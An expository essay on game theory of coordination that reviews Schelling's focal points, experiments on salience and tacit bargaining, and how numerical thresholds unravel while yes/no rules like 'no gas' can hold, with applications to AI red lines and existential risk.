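# Focal Points, Taboos and Red Lines: Do Sharp Categories of Risk Help Actors Coordinate?

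## Sharp categories and graded measures of risk

People who want to limit a danger, whether it is a war, a weapon or a new technology, can measure it on a scale or sort it into classes. Suppose two governments are watching a civil war in a neighbouring country. One has announced that it may respond when the harm to civilians is bad enough, and the other that it must respond if the army uses gas. The first government has to judge, week after week, how bad the harm has become, and its allies have to guess at that judgement, while the second has to find out whether the army has used gas.

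The gas rule is cruder, since an army can kill many people without gas. But some theorists of conflict have long argued that rules like this, unlike the harm rule, let several actors coordinate and make promises easier to keep. People now apply the same reasoning to limits on artificial intelligence and to human extinction.

A graded measure is a scale on which risk or harm varies by degree, such as a probability, a death toll or a fraction of value lost. A category is a class that a case either falls into or does not. A threshold is a point on a graded scale where someone chooses to start a category. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a rule that other countries should impose sanctions on any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. The rule calls for sanctions at 1.1% but not at 0.9%, though the two countries have suffered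 almost equally. This threshold is arbitrary because the harm does not change sharply at 1%. A natural break is a point where the thing measured does change in kind, so a line there needs little explanation. Examples are the step from no gas to some gas and the step from a few survivors to none.

Many norms follow categories even where what people care about varies by degree. Human rights apply to every member of the species, although Hoffman and colleagues point out that some chimpanzees may be smarter than a young child. They find this puzzling because the standard models of social norms allow almost any rule to persist as long as people punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. A rule with a well-chosen threshold ought to do at least as well as one based on a category, and usually better.

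### The coordination game

The proposed explanation begins with a coordination game, a situation in which each actor does best by matching what the others do. In Hoffman and colleagues' version, two countries each decide, without talking first, whether to impose sanctions on a third. The payoffs in their worked example are as follows, with country A's first in each cell.

| | B imposes sanctions | B does nothing |
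|---|---|---|
| **A imposes sanctions** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A does nothing** | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A expects B to impose sanctions, A gets 4 by joining in and 2 by standing aside, so it joins. If A expects B to do nothing, A gets 0 by imposing sanctions and 4 by staying out, so it stays out. B reasons the same way. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither country would gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both countries impose sanctions, and in the other, neither does. The payoffs don't favor either equilibrium, because each is worth 4 to each country. The size of the harm doesn't either, because in this basic version of the model the payoffs are the same for a hundred deaths as for a hundred thousand. A's choice depends entirely on what it expects B to do.

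Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B imposing sanctions. Acting is worth 4*q* to A, and doing nothing is worth 2*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 − 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is two thirds, so A acts if *q* is higher than that and stays out if it is lower.

Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, give the general form. Write *a* for the payoff from acting together, *b* for acting alone, *c* for standing aside while the other acts, and *d* for the case where neither acts. The game is one of coordination if *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, and the break-even probability is

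*p* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*).

The worse the payoff from acting alone, the higher *p* is. If imposing sanctions alone gave A a payoff of −8 instead of 0, A would need to be about 86% sure that B would join before imposing them.

### Common knowledge and commitment

A's estimate of B depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B, and so on. So it matters whether everyone merely knows a fact or it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the teacher will be late but thinks she is the only one who does. Once one of them says aloud that the teacher will be late, they all learn that the others know it too.

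The difference can determine whether countries in the sanctions game act. Suppose countries A and B have so far done nothing, and an atrocity then takes place. If A has heard of it but thinks B has not, A expects B to do nothing, and so does nothing too. If both have heard, but A thinks B is unaware that A has heard, A expects B to hold back for that reason, and again holds back itself. Dalkiran and colleagues, who build on a result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, show that this reasoning applies to two-player coordination games generally. They also show that less than perfect common knowledge can suffice. It is enough if each player believes with probability at least *p* that things are no longer normal, believes with at least that probability that the other believes it, and so on. (For the players to keep doing nothing in normal times, a matching condition, with probability 1 − *p*,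 has to hold then.) For the payoffs in the table, *p* is two thirds.

This lets public events influence people more than the information in them would alone. Tunisians had lived with repression and poverty for years before the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. Dalkiran and colleagues' reading is that Tunisians already knew the government was inept, and that his death led them to revolt by making this common knowledge.

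Some joint efforts fail even though everyone knows what to expect. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who need each other's help to harvest it. The farmer with the later crop sees that, once she has helped, her neighbour will have nothing more to gain from her and will stay at home when her turn comes. So she does not help him, and both lose part of the harvest. The farmers lack commitment, an act that leaves an actor worse off if it goes back on its word. A deposit held by a third party would work, or a public promise that neither could break without losing the trust of the whole village.

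The argument for categories applies to actors who cannot bind themselves in advance, or can do so only in part. Governments dealing with one another are usually in that position. Hoffman and colleagues note that if the countries in their model could bind themselves in advance, a threshold on a graded scale could work as well.

### Focal points, taboos and red lines

A focal point is an option that actors converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. A taboo is a prohibition that people don't weigh against costs and benefits, because even considering a breach is shameful. A red line is a declared limit that nobody may cross, or that brings a stated response if crossed.

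Focal points, taboos and red lines come from rather different literatures. In Schelling's account, parties settle on a focal point because each expects the others to, and none of them needs to feel strongly about it. Feeling is central to the study of taboos. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) approaches weapons taboos through the psychology of protected values, which people resist trading off against other values. Writers on red lines look mostly at threats. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller 2017) treats a red line as a limit on nuclear capabilities that a state cannot cross without risking punishment. The limit can be set at several points, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. AI campaigners tend to use the phrase to mean a plain ban. The Inter-Parliamentary Union describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations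 in September 2025, as a demand for "categorical prohibitions" on building or using AI systems for certain purposes.

A single limit can be a focal point, a taboo and a red line. Schelling describes "no gas" as a focal point for the armies of the Second World War, and Dolan describes it as a taboo. It became a red line in 2012, when President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government against using chemical weapons. But the three don't always occur together. A demand that a country stop enriching uranium may be a red line even if nobody thinks enrichment is shameful, and two friends who meet under the station clock have a focal point but no prohibition.

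### Existential catastrophe: a category and its graded rival

The largest category in the debate is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

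Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, grant that extinction is a natural division and easy to understand. They hesitate to use it as the category because most of the damage can come earlier. In their example, the damage is mostly done when a world falls under a totalitarian regime with no chance of escape, but extinction comes only thousands of years later, when a supervolcano erupts. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds other cases in which people survive but most of the value of the future is lost. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, for instance, a small remnant might live on at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation.

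Even extinction takes some care to define. Greaves observes that humanity must die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster in itself if our descendants evolved into a different species or moved to other planets. She therefore favours defining the catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

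A definition of existential catastrophe that covers more than extinction has to account for degrees of loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the totalitarian regime. It is unclear whether this case meets Bostrom's definition, which they attribute to the fact that "potential isn't binary". They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where expected value means the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. This is still a category, but it is now based on a graded measure, and the word "large" doesn't set an exact threshold.

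The graded rival drops the cut and counts whatever share of the future's value is lost. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, show how the two ways of counting can part company. Let *P* be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if it does. An action changes the total by

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀),

where 0 marks the situation without the action and 1 the situation with it. The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the part after it is the gain from making a surviving world better.

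In MacAskill and Assadi's example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons by forming a strong world government, but this would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving future is worth 100 without the world government, forming it adds 1 by removing the risk and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, a net loss of 4. Someone who looks only at the probability of existential catastrophe would form it anyway. They quote Bostrom himself as saying that the concept is most useful where likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

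### The argument in four premises

Put together, mostly from Schelling and from Hoffman and colleagues, the case for sharp categories runs like this:

1. Some dangers can be averted only if several actors act jointly.
2. Joint action requires shared expectations about when to act.
3. Categories supply those expectations where graded measures do not.
4. What the actors gain in coordination exceeds what they lose by having the line in the wrong place.

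Actors who face such a danger should therefore agree on a category and hold to it, even though a graded measure would describe the danger more accurately.

Most of the theory depends on premise 3, which is supported by two different mechanisms. Schelling holds that expectations tend not to settle on a position that differs only by degree from its neighbours, because nobody has a reason to stop there rather than a little further on. Hoffman and colleagues look instead at errors of perception. A country whose own estimate of the harm falls right at a threshold can give only about even odds that another country's estimate falls on the same side. The premise may mean that graded measures cannot coordinate anyone, or only that they do so less well than sharp categories. Premise 4 needs much more support on the second, weaker reading.

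A line can be misplaced by forbidding too much as well as by allowing too much. Hoffman and colleagues mention that Franklin Roosevelt's military advisers thought gas would be more effective or more humane than conventional weapons at Iwo Jima. If they were right, the category ruled out the better option, and any assessment of premise 4 has to include that drawback.

Whether premise 1 holds depends on the danger in question, and the sections on international red lines for AI and on existential catastrophe discuss it. The section on focal points covers premise 2. The next four sections cover premise 3, through limits in kind and in degree, experiments with danger thresholds, the nuclear taboo, and red lines as public commitments. The section on the cost of an arbitrary threshold covers premise 4, which comes up again in the discussion of compute limits and company promises proposed for AI.

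## Focal points: how actors converge without an agreement

In the sanctions game, neither country can tell from the payoffs what the other will do. Small versions of this problem are common, as when a phone call drops and both callers get a busy signal because they ring back at once. Schelling believed that people solve such problems much more often than they would by chance, and he tested this by giving a set of puzzles to an informal sample of people.

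### Schelling's puzzles

The players could not talk, and they won only if their answers matched. Of the 42 people who had to name heads or tails, 36 chose heads. When the task was to meet somebody in New York without an agreed place or time, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling's respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, on a railway line that ends at Grand Central, and he suspected that this had helped. In a grid of sixteen squares, 24 of 41 people ticked the top left corner. When partners each had to split $100 into two piles in the same way, 36 of 41 made two piles of $50.

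No single property explains these choices. An option has to be prominent, but Schelling found that being the only one of its kind often counts for more. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people went to the house and would have met there, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. Uniqueness also matters with numbers. People who simply name a positive number choose various favourites, such as 3, 7, 13 or 100, but two fifths of those trying to match a partner wrote 1, which is unique in being the smallest.

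Precedent and simplicity also help actors converge. As an example of precedent, Schelling cites oil-royalty deals in the Middle East, several of which settled on a 50–50 split within a few years of the Second World War. He illustrates simplicity with a puzzle in which two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each proposes a division without consulting the other. Twelve of the sixteen people who tried it proposed $10 and $15, in proportion to income. One could argue that the richer person should pay at a higher rate, but no particular higher rate is obvious enough for each person to expect the other to choose it. When Schelling complicated the puzzle with details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead.

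Which choice seems obvious also depends on who is choosing. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to its centre, but if the plain were irregular in shape, only mathematicians would expect to meet each other at its centre of gravity.

### Why the payoffs cannot decide

Game theorists of the 1950s treated two games with the same payoffs as the same game, whatever the options were called. On that view, heads and tails are interchangeable, because any payoff-based argument for choosing heads is an equally good argument for choosing tails. A player who reasons only from payoffs can therefore do no better than toss a coin. Schelling replied that the names are part of the game. He thought a theory of rational play should not leave people worse off than they would be without it.

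Focal points have proved hard to fit into formal game theory. *Focal Points* (Janssen 1997) describes an early attempt by the philosopher David Gauthier. Two people want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras, and each gets a payoff of 5 if they do. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from there run to St Pancras, which makes it the salient station. Gauthier redescribed the choice as one between seeking the salient station and ignoring salience, which means picking a station at random. Both should seek the salient station, because they then meet and each get 5. If either picks at random, they meet half the time, so each can expect 2.5.

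The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that anyone who can think of seeking the salient station can also think of avoiding it. Two people who both avoid it will meet at Marylebone and also get the payoff of 5, so they still have two equally good rules and no way to choose between them. Precedent has the same problem. If the two met at St Pancras last time, each could decide to return there or to switch stations, and either rule would bring them together if both followed it. People do repeat what worked, but the payoffs don't explain why.

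### Three explanations of salience

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), began with recurring coordination problems. He defined a convention as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it as long as others do, all of which is common knowledge. Driving on the left is a standard example. Lewis thought that people facing a new problem pick the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to pick another, and that expecting others to do this gives everyone a reason to do the same. His account explains well how conventions last, but it assumes that people notice the same things in the first place.

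Level-k theories, and the closely related theory of cognitive hierarchies, build on that starting point. They begin with a player who picks whatever appeals to her without thinking about her partner. A player one level up expects a partner like that and chooses what such players pick most often. A player at the next level responds to the player below, and so on. If most people's unthinking choice is Paris, players at every higher level choose it too. If unthinking choices are spread evenly over several cities, further thinking doesn't help players coordinate much.

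The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that players reason as a team. Each player asks which rule would work best for the pair if both followed it, rather than trying to predict what the other will do. A team reasoner may therefore choose an option that nobody would pick for its own sake, because it is the only odd one out.

A rule like that works only if both players see the oddity, and Bacharach made this part of the theory. In an example that Janssen describes, two players win a prize if they choose the same block out of ten. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. Everyone notices the colours, but only players who look closely notice that one of the red blocks has a wavy grain. Let *v* be the probability that a player notices the grain, and suppose that players who notice it think their partners have noticed it with the same probability. If those who notice all choose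 the wavy block, each expects to win with probability *v*. If they choose yellow instead, they win half the time, because nothing distinguishes the two yellow blocks. So they should choose the wavy block if *v* is above one half, and a yellow block otherwise. The wavy block's uniqueness doesn't help players who doubt that their partners have looked closely enough, and a line that only specialists can recognise has the same weakness.

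This explanation is hard to test. Janssen points out that unless researchers can measure *v* separately from people's choices, they can make the theory fit almost any result.

### Picking and matching

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran some of the first controlled experiments. They asked people to name a car manufacturer, a mountain or a year, among other things, and compared what people said when simply giving an answer with what they said when trying to match a partner. To measure success they used the probability that two people drawn at random gave the same answer. If *n* people answer and *m*ⱼ of them give answer *j*, this is

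*c* = Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

Players who were trying to match scored 0.80 for car manufacturers, 0.79 for mountains and 0.51 for years. People who answered without trying to match scored much lower, so players in coordination games do more than say the first thing that comes to mind. But the result fits both level-k thinking and team reasoning, since either would lead people to set their own favourites aside.

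To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the odd one out is not the popular choice. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden later tested this with Nicholas Bardsley, using Dutch and English participants. The Dutch players chose from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Only 17% named Mannheim when guessing what someone else would pick, but 44% chose it when trying to match another player's choice, presumably because it is the only one that is not a capital. The English players had a similar list with Calais as the odd one out, and 61% of them chose Paris. Both groups coordinated fairly well, but in different ways.

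Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) take a less favorable view of people's skill at using focal points in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They gave students in San Diego cards with the names of two American presidents and a Chinese city, and paid $5 to those who chose the same card as an anonymous partner. The students shuffled the cards first so that they could not use the order to coordinate. Other students either guessed which card a partner had freely picked or tried to match a partner by choosing the option that differed from the rest. The table gives the share who chose the city.

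| Options | Guessing a partner's free pick | Trying to match | Looking for the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% |

When the options included two obscure presidents, most students trying to match choices picked the city, even when it was Tianjin. When the presidents were Lincoln and Washington, they did no better than chance, although almost everyone could find the odd one out when asked to. Famous names seem to make people wonder which is most famous, and they stop looking for a rule.

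These results cast some doubt on premise 3. The distinction between a city and a president in these games is very sharp, and all the players could see it, but they mostly failed to use it when the alternatives to the city were famous. A sharp boundary is therefore not enough to make a focal point. Players also have to expect one another to treat that boundary as the one that matters.

### Do language models find the same things obvious?

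Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, asked more than 20 language models the Dutch and English questions. Their main comparison uses seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. They asked each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

When told simply to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did, probably because people have personal favourites. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Dutch questions but much worse on the English ones. Where the human choice depended on culture, the models tended to choose the structurally central option.

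More reasoning did not help, and sometimes made things worse. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first item on the list, which is a poor rule when a partner may see the list in a different order. Asking the models for the option most salient to humans also had little effect, but asking for the one most culturally relevant to humans raised their performance to the human level or above.

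This looks more like Schelling's account of coordination than a contest over who reasons most deeply. Thinking about what a partner thinks helps only if both start with roughly the same associations. So a line that people find obvious may not be obvious to AI agents that negotiate or act for them, at least without a hint about where to look.

### When the obvious choice favours one side

Schelling also tried puzzles in which the players preferred different options. In one, A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the amounts are reversed if both choose tails. Sixteen of 22 As chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 Bs, even though both choosing tails would have paid them more. Schelling thought the Bs had little choice, because they needed some signal to coordinate on and only one was available.

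His results are weaker than he made them sound. In the version without a conflict, two people drawn at random would have matched about 75% of the time. With the conflict, an A and a B would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found a more drastic effect in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose X or Y, and they were paid only if their choices matched. X was the salient label. In the equal version, each player got $5 for a match. In the unequal versions, one player got $5 and the other got either slightly more or much more, and which player got more depended on whether they matched on X or Y. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) give the results in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

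| Payoffs from a match | Players choosing X | Chance that two players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs took the players' rate of coordination from well above chance to well below it. When the larger payoff was $5.10, the players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than the other players were, as if each side were deferring to the other. When it was $6 or $10, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, and so failed to coordinate.

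Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with all the payoffs divided by ten or tripled, and broadly confirmed the earlier results. In the unequal games, the rate of coordination did not change with the stakes, even though people might concentrate harder for more money. It stayed close to the rate for players who choose at random with the probabilities that standard theory prescribes, which is about 44% for payoffs of $5 and $10.

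However, the way a problem is posed matters a good deal. Players in the X and Y games choose between two ready-made distributions of money, whereas in most real bargaining people make claims on something of value. In the experiment reported in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), each player proposed which of several valuable objects to take. Cues that had no effect on the payoffs, such as which player an object lay nearer to, linked players to objects. These cues worked as powerful focal points and helped the players obtain more of the available money. People seem to find it easier to think "I take what is near me" than "I accept the option that pays you more", even where the two amount to the same thing.

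In an earlier experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues describe, a cue drew some players away from the more obvious division. Two players held four playing cards each and had to divide £10, which they could win only by pooling their four aces. The number of aces each player held had no bearing on what they could claim. When each held two, 95% asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, about half of each group asked for £5. A third of the players with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for £7.50. Many players with three aces asked for an amount in between, including 24% who asked for £6. The aces shifted expectations, but not enough to replace the equal split, and some pairs left money unclaimed.

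How much the cues help also depends on what players know about the payoffs. Isoni (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, reports that players who knew only their own payoffs could not ignore them, even though this knowledge did not help them coordinate, and the cues had little effect. The cues helped more when nobody had exact information about payoffs, but still less than in games where players' interests did not conflict.

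Communication can make up for much of this. Isoni and colleagues describe a game by Russell Cooper and co-authors in which one outcome gives the row player 600 points and the column player 200, and another gives the reverse. Without communication, pairs reached the row player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. When the row player could first send a non-binding message saying what she would do, they reached it 96% of the time. That outcome gave the column player the smaller share, but 200 points was still better than the nothing he would have received if they had failed to coordinate.

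### How far this supports sharp categories

The experiments provide good evidence for premise 2, that joint action requires shared expectations. Players with the same options and payoffs do well or badly depending on whether each has some way to know what the other expects. The experiments provide less support for premise 3, that categories supply those expectations where graded measures do not.

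A scale has focal points of its own, so the strong reading of premise 3, that graded measures cannot coordinate anyone, looks wrong. People settle on half of $100, or on a tax in proportion to income, without communicating. Governments that could talk to each other did much the same when they had to share the cost of the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration in the 1940s. They considered many formulas and ended up with 1% of gross national product, which Schelling calls about the simplest formula and roundest number imaginable.

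But a scale has few focal points. If a careful study of the harm put the best threshold at 0.7%, no actor would expect the others to choose 0.7% unprompted, and they would probably end up at 1% or at zero. A graded measure is attractive mainly because actors can set the threshold wherever it does the most good. They cannot use most of that freedom when they have to coordinate without an agreement, so the graded measure loses part of its advantage over a category. The weaker claim, that categories help actors coordinate better than scales do, still holds.

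Unequal stakes are the larger worry. The sanctions game pays both countries the same in either equilibrium, as in the $5 and $5 game. But if one country trades heavily with the offender, it would prefer that both do nothing, and the game becomes more like those in which salient labels stopped working. The same could happen among AI companies if a limit on a technical measure binds one of them much sooner than its rivals. A limit that armies recognise in war without discussing it may also hurt one side more than the other. Nothing in the experiments suggests that categories are immune to this problem, since the labels X and Y are themselves categories.

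Focal points may still work in some cases where interests differ. The players in these games were mostly strangers who met once and could not speak, whereas governments can talk for years. Schelling thought that negotiators who can talk still need a focal point, because a negotiation has to end somewhere, and each side stops conceding only where it expects the other to stop demanding more. If talks have a fixed deadline, each side must make its final offer without hearing the other's reply, so the last moment is like a game played without communication.

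Because a focal point can favour one side, actors also have a reason to fight over what becomes focal. The United States preferred the 1% formula for relief. In another experiment that Isoni and colleagues review, Roth and Malouf had pairs bargain over 100 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning the player's own cash prize. Players who knew only their own prize commonly split the points equally. When both knew that the prizes differed, they often agreed on the split that equalised their expected winnings. Both splits are equal in some sense, but the second gives more points to the player with the smaller prize. Schelling noticed that much of the bargaining is over before formal talks begin, once somebody has decided whether the committee is there to share out "dues" or "taxes".

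## Why a limit in kind can hold where a limit in degree unravels

Schelling was mainly interested in armies at war, and he used the coin and map puzzles to lead up to that subject. Two governments may both want to limit a war, but they can seldom meet to agree on the limits. Each may fear that an offer to talk will look like weakness, and one of them may prefer to leave the limits vague so that the other stays afraid of a wider war. Schelling therefore looked for limits that both sides could recognise without discussing them.

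In her introduction to the Veritas paperback edition of Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, Slaughter explains why he thought this had become urgent. Governments used to see military action as an alternative to bargaining. With nuclear weapons, victory in a great war would be hard to tell from catastrophe, so fighting became a form of bargaining.

### Where armies stop

In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players command opposing armies on the same map. Without communicating, each draws the line that his troops will occupy. Both want as much ground as they can get, but the armies will fight if the lines overlap or leave a sizeable gap. Of 45 players, 28 drew the line exactly along the river, while 15 of the other 17 produced 14 different lines. The map had several roads, so the roads didn't help players settle on the same line.

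A retreating army that stops at a river can also expect its enemy to believe it will fight there. If it gives up the river and halts two miles further on, the enemy has no reason to think it won't give up another two. Schelling finds the same pattern in bargaining over money. Someone who has been demanding 60% can come down to 50% and hold firm, but if he comes down to 49%, the other side will assume he will keep conceding.

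"No gas" works like a river boundary because both sides can identify the limit. Two armies that each allowed themselves some gas would have to settle by guesswork how much to use, against which targets and in reply to what. If one fired more gas shells than usual, the other could not tell a local commander's excess from a decision to escalate.

The limits in the Korean War fit this account fairly well. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, a blog post on limited war, lists restraints on both sides. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Its enemies did not bomb anything in South Korea, even around the vital port of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan. They also left American ships at sea alone, apart from fire from shore batteries. None of these limits allowed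 a set amount of bombing across the line. Each side could also retaliate by dropping its own restraints. Still, both may have held back mainly because they feared a larger war. Nobody tried a numerical limit on raids into China, so the war does not show that one would have failed.

The distinction between kind and degree is also not entirely sharp. "No gas" is a point on a scale, at zero shells, just as 50% is. Schelling observes that even parallels of latitude have lasted as dividing lines, although nothing on the ground changes there. His argument only requires a point that stands out from the points on either side of it, and differences in kind are one good source of such points.

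### Slippery slopes and Schelling fences

A single person can have this problem with his own later decisions. In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He would refuse any pill that turned him into a murderer, but this one seems harmless and he could give the money to charity, so he takes it. Then the offer comes again, and a slightly less peaceful Gandhi has to decide. If each version of him is willing to become up to 5% worse than he is at that moment, he never wants to stop.

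Refusing the first pill would cost him a million dollars and prevent almost no harm. He does better if he settles on five pills in advance and gives his most precious possessions to a friend, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Some writers call a line like this a Schelling fence, a point that actors choose beforehand and commit to defend. The fence holds because of the commitment, since nothing special happens at the fifth pill.

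Groups can slide in the same way. Imagine a country where 49% of the people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small faiths have 1% each. If the atheists propose to ban one faith, the other fifty may not mind, since they never liked it. After three bans, the remaining faiths have 48% between them, and the atheists can outvote them on everything. The faiths would have been safer if they had defended every faith from the start. They could easily agree on "ban none", whereas each would draw up a different list of exceptions.

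Such slopes are slippery only if each step makes people less willing or less able to resist the next. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes several ways this can happen, such as one step lowering the cost of another. Often, though, a step doesn't weaken resistance to the next. Several European countries, for example, have long banned Holocaust denial and still protect most unpopular speech. Once people are used to an exception, the limit can hold there even without a natural break.

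### Why a cutoff unravels

Actors who agree exactly where the line is can still fail to act on it, because they may see the harm differently. Hoffman and colleagues formalise this problem.

In the sanctions game, a government acts only if it thinks the probability that the other will act is at least *p*, which we set at 0.7. Their rule is to sanction any regime that kills more than 10,000 civilians. Each government privately estimates the death toll. The estimate can be wrong by up to 1,000 in either direction, and every error in that range is equally likely. Neither has any prior reason to expect one toll more than another.

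Suppose a government's estimate is exactly 10,000. The true toll could be anything from 9,000 to 11,000, so the other government's estimate could be anything from 8,000 to 12,000 and is as likely to be above 10,000 as below. The chance that the other government will act is therefore 0.5, which is less than 0.7, so this government stays out. It also stays out if its estimate is 10,100, since the chance is still only 0.55.

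More generally, let ε be the largest possible error and *z* the amount by which a government's estimate exceeds the cutoff. For *z* between 0 and 2ε, the chance that the other's estimate is also above the cutoff is

1 − (2ε − *z*)² / 8ε².

This reaches 0.7 when *z* is about 0.45ε, which here is about 450 deaths. So each government does better to wait until its estimate is about 10,450. But each can work out that the other will do the same. A government with an estimate of 10,450 then faces even odds again, so it waits for about 10,900, and so on. After 23 rounds the cutoff has passed 20,000, and it keeps rising until neither government ever acts.

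Hoffman and colleagues' formula gives a smaller step of about 0.37ε. The formula is correct for *p* below one half but not above it, and the probability distribution they derive gives 0.45ε. The error affects only how fast the limit unravels.

When *p* is below one half, the cutoff moves the other way. If *p* were 0.3, a government with an estimate slightly under 10,000 would see a nearly even chance that the other will act. That is more than the 0.3 it needs, so it would act too. The cutoff would keep falling until both governments imposed sanctions over any harm at all. It would stay at 10,000 only if *p* were exactly one half.

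More accurate estimates don't prevent this. If the largest error were 10 deaths, each step would be 4.5 deaths instead of 450, but the steps would continue. The governments also can't just agree to consider only whether their estimates are above or below the line, because a government whose estimate is 10,003 knows that it is close and does better to use that knowledge.

The result also holds for larger groups. Suppose there are eleven governments, and one has an estimate right at the cutoff. It should think that the number of other governments above the cutoff is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten. If it needs at least seven of them to join in, the chance that enough will is four in eleven, or 36%.

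Lecture slides that MIT OpenCourseWare published for a 2013 course suggest that countries could reach the same result by learning from experience, without going through 23 rounds of reasoning. If the cutoff is 100,000 deaths, a country that acts on an estimate of 101,000 will often act alone, and it will soon stop acting on such estimates. Later it will learn the same lesson at 102,000. Reaching 200,000 might take a "REALLY long time", according to the slides. Hoffman and colleagues simulated this kind of learning in a population where everyone began with the same low cutoff, more successful strategies spread, and a few players switched strategies at random. When *p* was above one half, the average cutoff rose steadily until nobody punished anything.

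The simulated players learned over many rounds. Governments face mass atrocities much less often, and most atrocities are far from the cutoff, so a numerical rule might last for decades before this process weakened it much. The argument shows that private estimates make such a rule unstable, but not that it will collapse soon.

### Why a yes/no rule can hold

Now suppose the rule is to impose sanctions if the regime uses gas. Each government sends its own team of inspectors, who reach the right answer 95% of the time, and the teams' errors are independent. Before the inspection, there is a 50% chance that the regime has used gas.

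If a government's inspectors find gas, there is a 0.95 chance that the regime really used it, in which case the other inspectors find it with probability 0.95. There is a 0.05 chance of a false alarm, in which case the others report gas only if they make the same mistake, with probability 0.05. The chance that the other government has also found gas is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905.

That is well above 0.7, so the government acts. If its inspectors find nothing, the chance that the other government's inspectors have found gas is 0.095, so it stays out. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues show in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms* that these figures make the rule stable for any *p* between 0.095 and 0.905. Either finding leaves a government fairly sure whether the other will act.

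But the prior of one half is generous. Let *g* be the probability of a gas attack before the inspection and *e* the chance that inspectors get it wrong. A government that finds gas should then believe that the other has found it too with probability

[*g*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *g*)*e*²] / [*g*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *g*)*e*].

With inspectors who are right 95% of the time, this falls to 0.79 if *g* is 20%. If *g* is 1%, it falls to 0.195, because most findings of gas are then false alarms. For *p* = 0.7, such inspectors are good enough only if *g* is at least about 12%. If *g* is 1%, inspectors have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

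The better people obey a ban, the rarer breaches are, and the more accurate detection has to be for others to act together on a report of one. Governments can ease the problem by sending inspectors only when there are already reports of an attack, because a breach is then more likely to have happened. Even so, a rule about a category that outsiders can barely verify may do no better than a numerical cutoff.

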